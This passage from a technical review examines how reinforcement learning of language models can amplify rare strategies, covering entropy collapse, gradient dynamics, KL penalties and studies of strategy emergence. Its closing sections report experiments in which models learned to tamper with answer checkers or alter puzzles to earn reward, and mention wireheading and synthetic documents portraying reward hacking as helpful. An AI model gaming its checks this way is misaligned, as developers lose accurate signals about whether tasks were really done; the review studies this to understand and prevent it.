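3. A reward can directly strengthen only a strategy that appears in a rollout.
4. Drift toward rare strategies therefore slows down and eventually stalls.

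Cui and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they say that a policy with almost no entropy cannot explore new paths. Wang, Li and colleagues go further and argue that a valid option effectively disappears once its probability times the number of samples is below 1. They call zero probability an "absorbing state" that training cannot leave. But an option below their threshold can still be sampled. With 4,096 samples per batch, the threshold is a probability of one in 4,096, and an option with half that probability would still appear in 39% of batches.

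Other writers attribute collapse to the objective or the update rule. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward is enough to cause collapse, so too little exploration doesn't fully explain it. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposes an update that stops reinforcing an action once the model's value estimates already predict its reward. Its test case is wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal. The post claims that a system trained with this update would not collapse onto wireheading even if it tried it, but one co-author doubts that practical algorithms would try it at all, which is a version of the third premise.

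A rare strategy can grow while entropy is falling if it has a higher reward than the common strategies and the model samples it. The higher reward gives it a higher advantage, so updates do not always favor common strategies.

### When the rare strategy pays no more

A checker gives the same reward to two strategies that always succeed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) states a theorem that the best policy without regularization puts all its probability on a single correct response, but its proof shows only that every distribution over correct responses is equally good. The objective therefore allows collapse but does not require it, and it provides no reward for restoring a rare correct strategy.

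The outcome then depends on the update rule. The natural gradient preserves the ratio between two correct strategies, while the ordinary gradient shifts it further toward the more common one. Suppose a common correct strategy has a share of 70%, a failing one has 30%, and a rare correct one has one in a million. By the time the ordinary gradient has raised the success rate to 99%, the rare strategy's share has fallen from its starting value by a factor of 4.6, and at 99.9% it has fallen by a factor of 14.5.

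A model with limited flexibility may also lose correct answers because it cannot always remove the invalid sequences while keeping every valid one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy models with this limitation, in which each token depends only on the one before it. All eight randomly chosen starting models moved toward producing only valid outputs, and their entropy collapsed toward zero. Large language models are far more flexible, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but doesn't show how strong it is in practice.

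### When the rare strategy pays more

Suppose a model has two strategies. The rare one has a share $q$ of one in a million and always earns 1, while the common one always earns 0. The expected reward is $q$, so the advantages are $1-q$ and $-q$. The quantity to follow is the log-odds

$$\ell = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which starts at −13.8 and reaches 0 at parity, when both strategies are equally likely. With a step size $\eta$, the exact expected updates are

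$$\Delta\ell = \eta \quad\text{(natural gradient)}, \qquad \Delta\ell = 2\eta\,q(1-q) \quad\text{(ordinary gradient)}$$

The natural gradient changes the log-odds by the same amount at every update. At $\eta = 0.1$, the rare strategy reaches parity after about 138 updates. The ordinary gradient has an extra factor of $q(1-q)$, which is about one in a million at the start, so reaching parity takes about 5 million updates. The first doubling, from one to two in a million, takes half of those updates.

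| Starting share | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient, standardized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 46 | about 540 | about 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | about 50,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 138 | about 5 million | about 10,000 |

The last column shows the results when the advantages are divided by their standard deviation, $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. For a one-in-a-million success, this division makes the advantage about 1,000 times larger at first and reduces the number of updates to about 10,000.

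GRPO cannot amplify advantages that much with ordinary group sizes. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of 2.65, not 1,000, so the 5 million updates only fall to about 1.9 million. Standardizing also helps much less if the common strategy sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.49, so dividing by it only about doubles the advantages.

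### Competition from a good but inferior strategy

The rare strategy takes much longer to catch up if the common one is mediocre rather than useless. Suppose the common strategy has a share of 70% and earns 0.6 on average, a failing strategy has 30% and earns 0, and the rare one still starts at one in a million and earns 1. The natural gradient brings the rare strategy level with the common one in about 336 updates. The ordinary gradient takes more than a trillion, and the rare strategy's share first falls to about one in 50 billion. Without the failing strategy, the ordinary gradient would take about 12.5 million updates.

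*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains this delay as self-trapping. Worse strategies pull the average reward below what the common strategy earns, which gives the common strategy a positive advantage. Its logit then grows at nearly full speed, while the best strategy's logit grows at a rate proportional to its tiny probability. In the example, the common strategy's lead over the best one keeps growing until failures are only about 1.3 times as common as the best strategy. Reaching that point takes an extremely long time because the ordinary gradient removes failures more and more slowly.

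Self-trapping can also occur at less extreme odds. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) used three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and began with 94% of the probability on the worst. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When those two starting values were swapped, the policy moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape. Both runs used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the delay.

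A strategy may also earn more reward than the alternatives only after the model has learned to carry it out. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem with a long chain of states, in which the value of the best action in one state depends on what the policy does in others. The best action's logit keeps falling until the policy has improved elsewhere in the chain. A language model could similarly stop using a promising method because its early attempts contain too many mistakes.

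Mei and Osband analyze the Delightful Policy Gradient, a modified update from Osband's earlier work that gives little weight to unusual failures and more to unusual successes. In its limiting form, which ignores every negative advantage, the time to escape is proportional to the logarithm of the initial odds rather than to the odds themselves. The proof assumes that each action has its own logit. They also construct a case with shared parameters in which the modified update gets stuck at an inferior policy, because what helps in one situation hurts in another. Even so, a small neural network with shared parameters recovered from bad starting points faster with the modified update on an image-recognition task.

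These update counts are idealized. The step size of 0.1 is a change in a logit, not a network's learning rate, and a language model chooses a strategy through many tokens. If a strategy depends on three unusual tokens, one reward raises the probability of all three. A method that is rare on hard problems may be common on easier ones, and rewards there could raise its probability everywhere, but updates on unrelated problems could just as easily suppress it. The common strategy may also improve during training. If its success rate rises from 60% to 95%, the rare strategy's lead in success rate shrinks from 0.40 to 0.05, and its growth slows by a factor of eight.

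### Chance and premature commitment

Expected updates include the rare strategy's contribution at every step, but in real training the strategy contributes only when it is sampled. This difference matters most for the natural gradient, which is fast because it divides each sampled action's update by the action's probability. At a probability of one in a million, the expected change of 0.1 in the strategy's logit is an average of no change in almost every sample and a jump of about 100,000 when the strategy appears. With 4,096 samples per update, the first appearance would take about 244 updates on average, longer than the 138 updates needed to reach parity in the expected-update calculation.

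Each rewarded rollout of the common strategy lowers the share of every strategy the model did not sample. GRPO weakens this effect because the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the direct changes to an unsampled strategy's logit cancel out, but its share can still fall. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains six successes from a strategy with a 70% share and two failures from one with a 30% share. With a step size of 0.1 and updates averaged over the group, every unsampled strategy loses about 1.8% of its share, including any that would have done better.

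Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied how such losses can become permanent. In one experiment, a policy chose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. They used the natural gradient with a baseline of −1, so both actions got positive advantages and any sampled action became more likely. They call this behavior committal. Over 100 runs of 200 steps each, the policy ended up at the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs for three increasingly large step sizes.

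Their theory gives a lower bound on the chance that a policy never tries the better action. If that action starts with a probability of one in a million and the step size is 0.1, the bound is about 99.999%, even if training continues forever. Each sample of the worse action makes the better one less likely, so the chances of trying the better one add up to only about one in 100,000. This is probably the clearest case of the self-limiting argument.

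Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) generalize the result in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* with a measure they call the committal rate. This is how quickly the combined probability of all other actions would shrink if the policy kept sampling the same action forever. Under the ordinary gradient, it shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so the policy is certain to try another action eventually. Under the natural gradient without a baseline, the probability shrinks exponentially. The corresponding sum is finite, so the policy may never try another action.

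Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns only from its own samples, and commits to good and bad actions equally fast, cannot both guarantee finding the best action and converge faster than $1/t$. The ordinary gradient avoids settling permanently on the wrong action but can be extremely slow. The natural gradient is faster but can get stuck this way. They note that running several copies from different random starts reduces this risk.

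These theorems do not apply directly to GRPO because they concern updates without a suitable baseline. In Chung and colleagues' two-action problem, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 makes every update favor the better action. They also tested three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, where the best action started with a probability of only 0.6%. With the policy's expected reward as the baseline, all 15 plotted runs reached the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that this kind of baseline can ensure that the sampled natural gradient reaches the best policy.

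GRPO's group mean estimates the same baseline, so a group in which every rollout earns the same reward does not push the model further toward the strategy it already favors. The rare strategy can still lose probability in groups with mixed rewards, but this decline slows as success becomes routine and such groups become less common.

A rare strategy may not grow noticeably even if the policy avoids permanent commitment. Under the ordinary gradient with a step size of 0.1, a rare strategy's share rises by about 7% when it produces the only success in a group of eight. Five such successes would raise its share from 1 to 1.4 in a million.

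### When the model never samples the strategy

A strategy that never appears gets no direct reinforcement, however high its reward would be. Whether it appears depends on the number of responses sampled as well as the entropy. The survey runs by Cui and colleagues used 4,096 responses per round for at most 1,200 rounds, or up to 4.9 million responses. If a strategy had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response throughout the longest run, the chance of never seeing it would be only 0.7%. If its probability fell tenfold after the first 100 rounds, the chance of never seeing it would be 42%. A strategy with a one-in-a-billion chance per response would almost certainly never appear, even if entropy did not fall.

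Wang, Li and colleagues argue that little is lost in such cases. Their method restores probability only to the reference model's eight highest-ranked tokens at each position. They reason that sampling would hardly ever find a correct path beyond those tokens, so excluding it does not reduce what the model can reach in practice. This is reasonable for a single search with a fixed policy, but training changes the policy and can make new paths reachable.

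For example, a strategy that requires three independent choices, each with a probability of 1%, has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled. If only the complete combination earns a reward, the model has to find all three by chance. But if each choice raises the success rate by a third on its own, the model can learn them separately. Under the ordinary gradient with a step size of 0.1, each would go from 1% to 50% in about 1,600 updates. Whether training can reach the complete strategy therefore depends more on whether the partial steps earn a reward than on the strategy's initial probability.

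Training can also use samples from elsewhere. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient finds the best action if the policy samples every action with a sufficiently large probability at each step. This condition is easy to meet with three actions, but impossible to meet across all the responses a language model could write. It would be more realistic to supply examples of particular strategies, but somebody or something would have to know about those strategies in advance.

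### How large a lead a KL penalty requires

A KL penalty limits the growth of a rare strategy even with unlimited training. The ideal policy, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes as unique, weights each response's reference probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If every response within a strategy earns the same reward, the ratio of a rare strategy to a common one becomes

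$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{rare})}{\pi^*(\text{common})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rare})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{common})}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{rare}} - R_{\text{common}}}{\beta}\right)$$

For a strategy that starts at one in a million, parity requires the exponential to equal about a million, and so a reward lead of $13.8\,\beta$. With $\beta = 0.04$, this is a lead of 0.55. If the rare strategy always succeeds and the common one always fails, the lead is 1, and the ideal policy uses the rare strategy about 72,000 times as often as the common one. With $\beta = 0.1$, parity would take a lead of 1.38, more than a reward of 0 or 1 can provide, and the rare strategy would stay at about 2%. (GRPO standardizes its rewards, so its penalty weights are not on quite the same scale.)

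The lead in reward has to hold between individual responses, not just on average. Suppose the common strategy succeeds in 60% of responses and the rare one in 90%. With a small $\beta$, the ideal policy avoids the incorrect responses of both strategies. The correct responses all earn 1, so they keep their original proportions relative to one another. The ratio of rare to common responses therefore grows by a factor of only about 1.5.

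*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to explain why equally rewarded rare answers stay rare. Changing $\beta$ does not change the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards, so a policy that heavily favors one correct answer before training still heavily favors it at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of diversity to correctly optimizing the objective. Their alternative, MARA, rescales the rewards so that all high-reward answers get substantial probability. According to the 2026 conference version, MARA improved diversity and performance in both language models and models that generate molecules.

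*SAGE* (2026) claims more broadly that this kind of penalty systematically gives too little weight to rare answers that deserve a reward. This is true if common answers earn the same reward, but not if the rare answer's reward is sufficiently higher. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in its theory of planning, where a KL penalty preserves variety when the base model is capable but can limit how much the probability of a valid step rises if the base model considers that step unlikely.

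The penalty guarantees that no strategy disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that collapse is impossible. But a nonzero probability can be as small as one in a billion, so this guarantee does little to protect a rare strategy.

The reward lead a rare strategy needs also depends on the form of the KL penalty. The usual penalty averages over the current model's responses, while the opposite version, forward KL, averages over the reference model's. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a condition under which the highest-reward strategy takes over with a forward KL penalty. A strategy that starts with a probability of one in a million needs a lead of about $2\beta$ to reach half of the total probability under forward KL,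 compared with $13.8\,\beta$ under the usual penalty.

### Entropy before, during and after a shift

A growing rare strategy raises entropy while its probability is below $e^{-H}$ and lowers entropy once its probability is above that threshold. Other changes in the policy can hide the early growth by lowering entropy at the same time. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the common strategy earns 0.6, the failing one 0 and the rare one 1. The updates follow the natural gradient with a step size of 0.1, and entropy is calculated over the three strategies.

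| Updates | Common | Failing | Rare | Entropy over strategies (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 0.0001% | 0.611 |
| 50 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 0.001% | 0.102 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.009 |
| 200 | 99.6% | under 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.027 |
| 336 | 50% | near 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 500 | 0.1% | near 0 | 99.9% | 0.011 |

Over the first 100 updates, entropy falls by more than 98%, while the rare strategy becomes 78 times as common. Entropy falls because the failing strategy is disappearing, and it started with far more probability than the rare one. Someone who stopped the run here would see an almost complete collapse and no obvious sign of the coming shift to the rare strategy.

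Entropy then rises as the rare strategy becomes nearly as likely as the common one, and falls again once the rare strategy dominates. Entropy is almost the same after 100 updates as after 500, although the model has switched strategies in between. Low entropy can therefore mean that a switch has not happened yet, never will, or is already complete.

Average token entropy would probably not reveal a rare strategy's growth, because a single choice between two strategies barely changes the average. To detect the growth, researchers would have to classify the responses by strategy and track each strategy's share.

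## Has reinforcement learning brought out strategies the base model rarely used?

Reinforcement learning has led models to regularly use some strategies that their base models hardly ever used, including a few that never appeared in thousands of base-model responses. In most of these cases, the model could learn the strategy in parts, or researchers had made it more likely beforehand. Without such help, ordinary GRPO tends to favor correct answers that were already likely.

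### Unlikely proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, measured this preference in formal theorem proving. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which writes proofs in Lean. A program can check every step of a Lean proof, so a lucky guess earns no reward. Training made one pass through about 9,600 theorems, in about 600 rounds of 16 theorems with 32 attempts at each. Pass@k improved for k from 1 to 16, but for large k (they tested up to 512) the model did worse than before training.

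To find the cause, He and colleagues ranked the attempts at each of the first 800 theorems by their probability before training, then checked which correct proofs training had made more probable. The more likely a correct proof had been before training, the more often it gained probability, and the least likely ones almost never did. They call this pattern rank bias.

Rank bias hurts pass@k at large k because improvement there depends on unlikely proofs. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more probable. Pass@512 rises from 63% to 70% for a theorem that the model proves once in 512 attempts on average, but it has almost no room to rise for a theorem that the model proves in half of its attempts, because it is already almost 100%.

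He and colleagues suspect that the optimizer causes the bias, since nothing in GRPO's objective favors likely proofs. The ordinary policy gradient could also cause the bias, because it shifts probability toward the more common of two equally good answers. However, their ranking applies to a proof's text rather than its method, so a proof can rank low because it is long or uses unusual variable names. Rank bias therefore doesn't directly show that GRPO neglects rare strategies.

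Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays slightly less for correct proofs that the model was already likely to write:

$$R'_i = R_i\left(1 - \beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the number of attempts, and the most likely attempt has rank 0. With $\beta_{\text{rank}} = 0.25$ and 32 attempts, a correct proof receives a reward of 0.75 if it was the most likely attempt and 0.99 if it was the least likely, while an incorrect proof receives 0.

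The next table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each method proved at least once in 32 attempts. Training used each theorem only once, so any gain over the untrained model must come from training on other theorems.

| Method | Passes over each batch | KL penalty weight | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | none | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
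| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

After training with ordinary GRPO, the model proved a net 153 more theorems than before, equal to 8% of those it had originally missed. With the unlikeliness reward and two passes, the net gain was 358 theorems, or 19%. This training also reversed the rank bias, so that unlikely correct proofs gained probability more often than likely ones.

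The improved runs also had a stronger KL penalty. In a separate run, He and colleagues strengthened only the penalty. This stopped pass@k from falling at large k but barely raised it above the untrained model's, so the penalty alone does not explain the gains.

Extra passes over each batch helped even without the unlikeliness reward and increased the number of different proofs. This seems to conflict with the finding by Jin and colleagues that more updates per batch lower entropy. The two results are hard to compare because the theorem-proving experiments included a KL penalty and measured the number of unique proofs instead of entropy.

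In the run with the unlikeliness reward and two passes, the number of unique proofs per round fell at first but later recovered, while it declined steadily in the other runs. He and colleagues measured entropy only in a toy problem with 128 possible actions, where the unlikeliness reward raised it substantially.

They then trained a model with the unlikeliness reward on about 11,000 theorems. Pass@128 rose from 83.1% to 88.8% on held-out theorems similar to the training set, but only from 49.2% to 50.6% on miniF2F, a standard test of theorem proving.

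### ProRL and its successors

ProRL, which Liu, Diao and colleagues published in May 2025, extends reinforcement learning to thousands of updates. It uses a KL penalty and occasionally replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training.

A fixed reference model limits how common a rare strategy can become, and resetting the reference model raises that limit. In the earlier example with a penalty weight of 0.1, a strategy that started at one in a million rose to only about 2%. If that policy becomes the new reference model, the same reward lead of 1 can raise the strategy above 99%.

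*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL as evidence that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do. The paper mentions two-dimensional puzzles formed from letters, on which the base model performs poorly. These puzzles come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues found more mixed results. ProRL lost more solvable problems than it gained, and its large improvement in graph coloring came from making an existing ability reliable, not from adding a new one. But its token entropy on math problems rose slightly, so prolonged training does not have to end in entropy collapse.

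Longer training eventually stopped helping. *BroRL* (2025) started from a later version of ProRL that had leveled off after 3,000 updates and continued training with the same 16 rollouts per prompt. The table shows the average scores.

| Additional updates | Math | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |

The researchers call this stagnation and degradation, although the programming score rose slightly. They then increased the number of rollouts per prompt without increasing the number of optimizer steps per round. After 98 hours, the model had exceeded all three scores that ordinary ProRL reached in 134 hours.

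This fits the idea that ProRL lacked useful samples rather than updates. A response with a probability of one in a thousand appears in 1.6% of groups of 16, but in 23% of groups of 256. However, we can't tell from benchmark scores which responses became more common, so the result does not prove that rare strategies produced the gain.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026) uses both approaches to train a model for science and mathematics problems, with a long training stage followed by one with larger groups of rollouts.

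*Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then leveled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* infers that training first discovers dormant reasoning patterns and then sharpens them. Yue and colleagues had instead found that their model's pass@256 on competition problems fell below its starting value.

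The data support the two phases better than they support the claim of discovery. Pass@1024 can rise a lot when the model's success rates increase only slightly on problems it could already solve. Learning the expected answer format could also raise the score early in training.

### Rare, recombined and new strategies

A strategy that seems new after training may have been present at a low rate, or it may combine steps the base model could already produce. A softmax gives every possible response some probability, so no strategy is strictly absent. Yu and colleagues define losing a solution strategy as a large drop in its probability, not as its complete removal. In practice, researchers call a strategy inaccessible if it never appears in a large number of samples. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about $3/n$.

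Sun and colleagues tested a strategy of this kind in puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by colored tape. They invented a new programming language for the solutions, so the base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, could not have memorized any. It failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from one family. These 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.02%.

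Ordinary GRPO rewarded only complete solutions, so it had nothing to reinforce and made no progress on this family. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This reward stopped improving after about 100 updates, when fewer than 0.01% of rollouts were complete solutions. Each update used 768 rollouts, so even at 0.01%, a complete solution would appear only about once in 13 updates.

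Partial credit had still brought the model close enough to learn from complete solutions. When Sun and colleagues switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The theory predicts this slow growth and sudden takeover when a rare strategy earns much more reward than the others. Sun and colleagues describe the takeover using success rates rather than entropy, so their account does not show whether entropy was falling before the success rate rose.

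On a harder family of puzzles, even partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles required similar reasoning. The model mastered the target puzzles after practicing on a family that also involved recognizing color patterns, but not after practicing on an equally difficult family that involved treating colors as binary numbers.

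The same researchers also tested whether a model can combine skills it learned separately. They trained it for 300 updates to write simulations of bouncing balls, with examples of rotating containers, moving containers, gravity and several other features. Its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70% on some combinations it had not practiced, such as a moving container with gravity. It stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution, such as recognizing that special starting conditions produce a repeating path.

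When a model is trained on natural language, it is hard to know whether a strategy was already in its original training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 symbols. The training data contained only single steps, each of which either expanded a symbol into a string or contracted a string back into its symbol. They then used GRPO to train the model to reduce long strings to a target symbol. Solving the harder problems one step at a time took more than the 256 tokens the model could write, so it usually needed a shortcut.

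One such shortcut combines several contractions in one step. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", a model can reduce "bae" directly to "a". The training data never included this step, but it follows from rules the model had learned.

The base model rarely solved the harder problems. The table gives its pass@k on 16 held-out problems at each difficulty level. Only level 1 problems can be solved in single steps within the token limit.

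| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

After GRPO, the model solved problems at all five levels within 16 attempts. Early in training, its successful solutions used mostly single steps. Shortcuts became more common from about update 5,000, and by about update 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. Most of the runs in which researchers have studied entropy collapse are far shorter than 12,500 updates.

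Easier problems probably made this possible. The training set included levels 1 to 3, where the model sometimes succeeded, and excluded levels 4 and 5. A shortcut that earned a reward on a level 2 problem could later become part of a level 5 solution. The sampler also drew only from the five most probable tokens at each position, so the shortcuts were new sequences of tokens that the model already ranked highly.

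GRPO also did better than a method that trained only on successful responses. That method copied every step of a successful response, including invalid ones that happened to do no harm. GRPO compares successes with failures, and its effect on a given type of step has the same sign as

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

where $n$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, and $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures contain the step. Suppose a group has two successes and two failures. If a valid shortcut appears in both successes and one failure, the result is +0.5 and the shortcut becomes more likely. If an invalid step appears in one success and both failures, the result is −0.5 and GRPO discourages it. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that choosing well among unusual steps mattered more than producing many of them, since the other method also tried plenty of shortcuts.

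Shortcuts also depended on the model's earlier training data, and developed only if that data often contained several contractions in a row. A model that had seen about as many contractions, but fewer in a row, did not develop shortcuts to the same extent.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time and then trained it with GRPO. The starting model rarely solved circuits that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, and each solution used at least one valid shortcut.

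The model applied two shortcuts correctly in all 42 circuits where they fitted, even though the variable names differed each time, so it had learned general operations rather than particular strings. In seven of nine cases, it also used a closely related shortcut that training had never required. But it never used a structurally different shortcut that would have worked in 11 circuits. The researchers tracked which steps the model used but did not report entropy in either experiment.

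### Exploits of faulty rewards

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks the answers. Such an exploit can be rare at first and still earn more reward than real attempts at the task, because it works even on problems the model cannot solve. Reward hacking is therefore a good test of whether a rare strategy can become dominant.

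In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles inside a small programming task. A model could solve the puzzle or tamper with the files that defined and checked it. Models earned reward by passing the check they could tamper with, while a second check, not used in training, recorded whether the answer was right.

The researchers trained eight models with GRPO without showing them any exploits. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated in about 60% of its final responses. The other six got better at solving the puzzles honestly. GRPO can therefore make a rare exploit common without demonstrations, though it did not do so for most models in this experiment.

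Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions, or fewer than 200, contained an exploit. The fine-tuned models still had exploit rates near zero when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to cheat within 100 updates, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with an exploit rate of 96%. Llama-3.1-8B remained almost entirely honest, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

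Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of exposure by fine-tuning three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, varying only the share that contained exploits. The table shows the approximate exploit rates the models reached during reinforcement learning.

| Exploits in the fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 19% | 40% |
| 10% or 20% | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

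A larger share of exploits also made cheating rise earlier. The share seems to matter more than the number. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate reached about 80% after training on 2,000 examples that included 100 exploits, but stayed below 20% after training on 15,600 that included nearly 200. The larger dataset also contained many more honest solutions, which may have made honest work more competitive with cheating.

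Fine-tuning influenced both which exploit spread and how fast it spread. In each model, reinforcement learning amplified one exploit and left the other almost unused. The 7-billion-parameter model that had seen examples nearly always tampered with the check, while the 3-billion-parameter model that had seen none changed the puzzle to one it could solve.

### Starting rates and the time until an exploit dominates

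Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that a higher starting rate of an exploit does not always lead to an earlier takeover, so growth depends on more than how common the exploit was at the start. They carried out 325 training runs on programming problems with one of two loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs averaged about 230 updates and together produced more than 19 million rollouts. The researchers recorded the first update at which at least half of the rollouts used the exploit.

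Some models that cheated more often before training took longer to reach that point than models that had hardly cheated. The same starting model also reached it at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per prompt.

The takeover happened earlier with more rollouts per prompt. GRPO's advantage calculation may explain part of this effect. If a rare exploit is the only response that earns a reward, the expected push toward it per prompt is proportional to its probability times $\sqrt{G-1}$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts. Increasing $G$ from 16 to 64, the range that Deng and colleagues tested, would roughly double that push.

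Chance also had a large effect on when takeover happened. When the researchers used the median of five real runs to predict the typical takeover time for the same setup, they were still off by 24% on average. Such variation is plausible if a rare strategy's growth depends on when its first few examples happen to appear.

Their simulator, SimHack, did better. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and any other response. At each simulated update, it draws responses from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using rules learned from earlier runs. A successful exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, SimHack predicted the median takeover time for eight new setups of the larger model with an error of 11%.

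An exploit can therefore spread to problems on which the model has never used it, and a calculation for a single problem would not capture this. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose a different order for the same problems, which nearly doubled the time before the exploit took over in real training. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made cheating worse.

### Exploits that researchers made more likely

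In some well-known experiments, the model was made more likely to try an exploit before reinforcement learning began. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of reward hacking in coding environments from the company's own production training. Before reinforcement learning, they told the model about possible exploits, either through additional training on synthetic documents or through a prompt. The study therefore shows how a model behaves after it learns to use a known exploit, but it is weaker evidence about how readily reinforcement learning finds one that the model would otherwise almost never try.

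Later experiments use similar preparation. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers because it exposes flaws in their training environments. The documents were meant to prevent reward hacking from leading to wider misbehavior, but they failed to do so. Such documents might also make exploits more likely from the start, so these experiments need to measure the exploit rate before and after training on them.

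*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a setup that can closely track an exploit's growth. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained base models on synthetic documents, taught them to follow instructions, and then trained them with GRPO on difficult programming tasks for 500 updates. They tested each model every 25 updates on problems not used in training. They also checked 400 responses that their detector had marked as exploits and confirmed all 400.

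### Exploit growth at high and low entropy

None of these studies compares how quickly a rare exploit spreads in high-entropy and low-entropy runs, so they do not show whether keeping entropy high would make an exploit appear sooner or whether early collapse would keep it rare.

Khalifa and colleagues offer indirect evidence about randomness after training. Their 7-billion-parameter model, which had learned to cheat from examples, cheated in 96% of responses when it always chose the most likely token and in 85% at a temperature of 1. For the 3-billion-parameter model, which had found its exploit without examples, the rate was about 60% in both settings. They interpret the first result as a sign that probability had collapsed onto a single exploit. But a fully collapsed model would behave almost the same in both settings, so the 11-point drop suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model still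 had other ways to respond.

The *SimHack* runs could provide better evidence. Deng and colleagues recorded the shares of correct solutions, exploits and other responses at each update, which is enough to calculate the entropy over these three behaviors, and they plan to release the data. But even a close correlation between that entropy and the spread of exploits would not show which causes the other, because the spread changes the entropy. A more direct test would start several runs from the same model, with the same exploit rate, and vary only how strongly training keeps entropy high.
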